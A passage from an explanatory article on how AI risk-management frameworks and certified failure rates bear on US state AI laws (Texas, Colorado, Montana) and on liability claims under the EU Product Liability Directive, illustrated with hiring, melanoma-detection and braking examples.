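Texas gives the RMF some direct legal force. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in effect since January 2026, bans a short list of practices, including developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation in certain ways, including through an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. The main RMF should qualify as such a framework.

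A certificate could help the company show that it followed the framework. But the defence depends on finding a violation, so a passing result would not trigger it. A failed test might, because the law also recognises testing as a way of discovering violations. The failure rate would matter less than in Europe. Under the Texas law, a discriminatory effect alone does not prove intent, so a failure rate could not by itself establish a violation or rule one out.

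Colorado came closer to making the RMF a standard of conduct. Its 2024 AI law would have required companies that use high-risk systems to run a risk management programme, with the RMF as one of the reference points. It also offered a defence to companies that found and corrected a violation and otherwise followed the RMF or a comparable framework. Colorado postponed the law's start to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law on automated decisions. The new law, due to take effect in January 2027, drops the risk management programme and the defence tied to the RMF.

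A 2025 Montana law is more limited. It requires organisations that use AI to control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy that considers the RMF or a similar standard. None of these laws specifies a failure rate, so a company in any of the three states would still choose its own threshold.

### What it could prove in a liability case

Meeting the Act's requirements does not protect a provider from claims for compensation. Levy and Perl suggest that a certified failure rate might become a benchmark in liability law, but leave the details to others. The main EU law for such claims is the new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product.

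The directive does not help a rejected job applicant. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. Neither discrimination nor a purely economic loss, such as losing the chance of a job, is enough for a claim. The applicant would have to rely on equality law, data protection law or national rules on negligence. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

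A patient whose melanoma the detector missed could claim compensation under the new directive. The patient would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. This limits how much a certificate can help the defence. Thorough testing is good evidence of care, which matters in a negligence case, but under the directive a careful manufacturer is still liable for a defective product.

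A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the manufacturer had certified that the detector missed fewer than 5% of cancers and had clearly told hospitals so, it could argue that nobody was entitled to expect a perfect detector and that one missed cancer did not prove a defect. A court could consider this argument along with the product's purpose, the applicable safety rules and the needs of its users, and might still decide that 5% was too many.

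Data from use could overturn the argument. A hospital might find that the detector had missed 8 of 60 cancers. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of missing at least that many would be about 1%. The patient could then argue that the product was less safe than its manufacturer had promised. In a 2015 case about Boston Scientific pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the EU's Court of Justice held that a device could be defective because it belonged to a group with a potential defect, without proof that the individual device had the fault. That reasoning makes failure rates relevant to defectiveness, although the patient would still have to show that the missed diagnosis caused harm, for example by delaying treatment.

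The new directive also makes it easier for a patient to obtain such data. Once the patient has presented a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include test logs, failed trial runs and monitoring data as well as the certificate. If the manufacturer does not disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once Articles 9 and 15 apply to medical devices, a certificate could help the manufacturer argue that it met those requirements, but proof of compliance would not establish that the detector was free of defects.

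Manufacturers can sometimes escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. A test on 59 cancers with no failures would be poor evidence for it. The legal standard is objective, so the manufacturer cannot rely on its small sample if a larger one or a known method would have revealed the fault.

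A certificate for the braking system would be an even weaker defence. Under the directive, courts must consider any failure of a product to fulfil its purpose if that purpose is to prevent harm. If the car did not brake for a pedestrian in clear view, a certified rate of one failure in a billion hours would show only that such failures should be rare. The court would have to decide whether a defect caused this one, and the car's records of the crash would usually be much better evidence.
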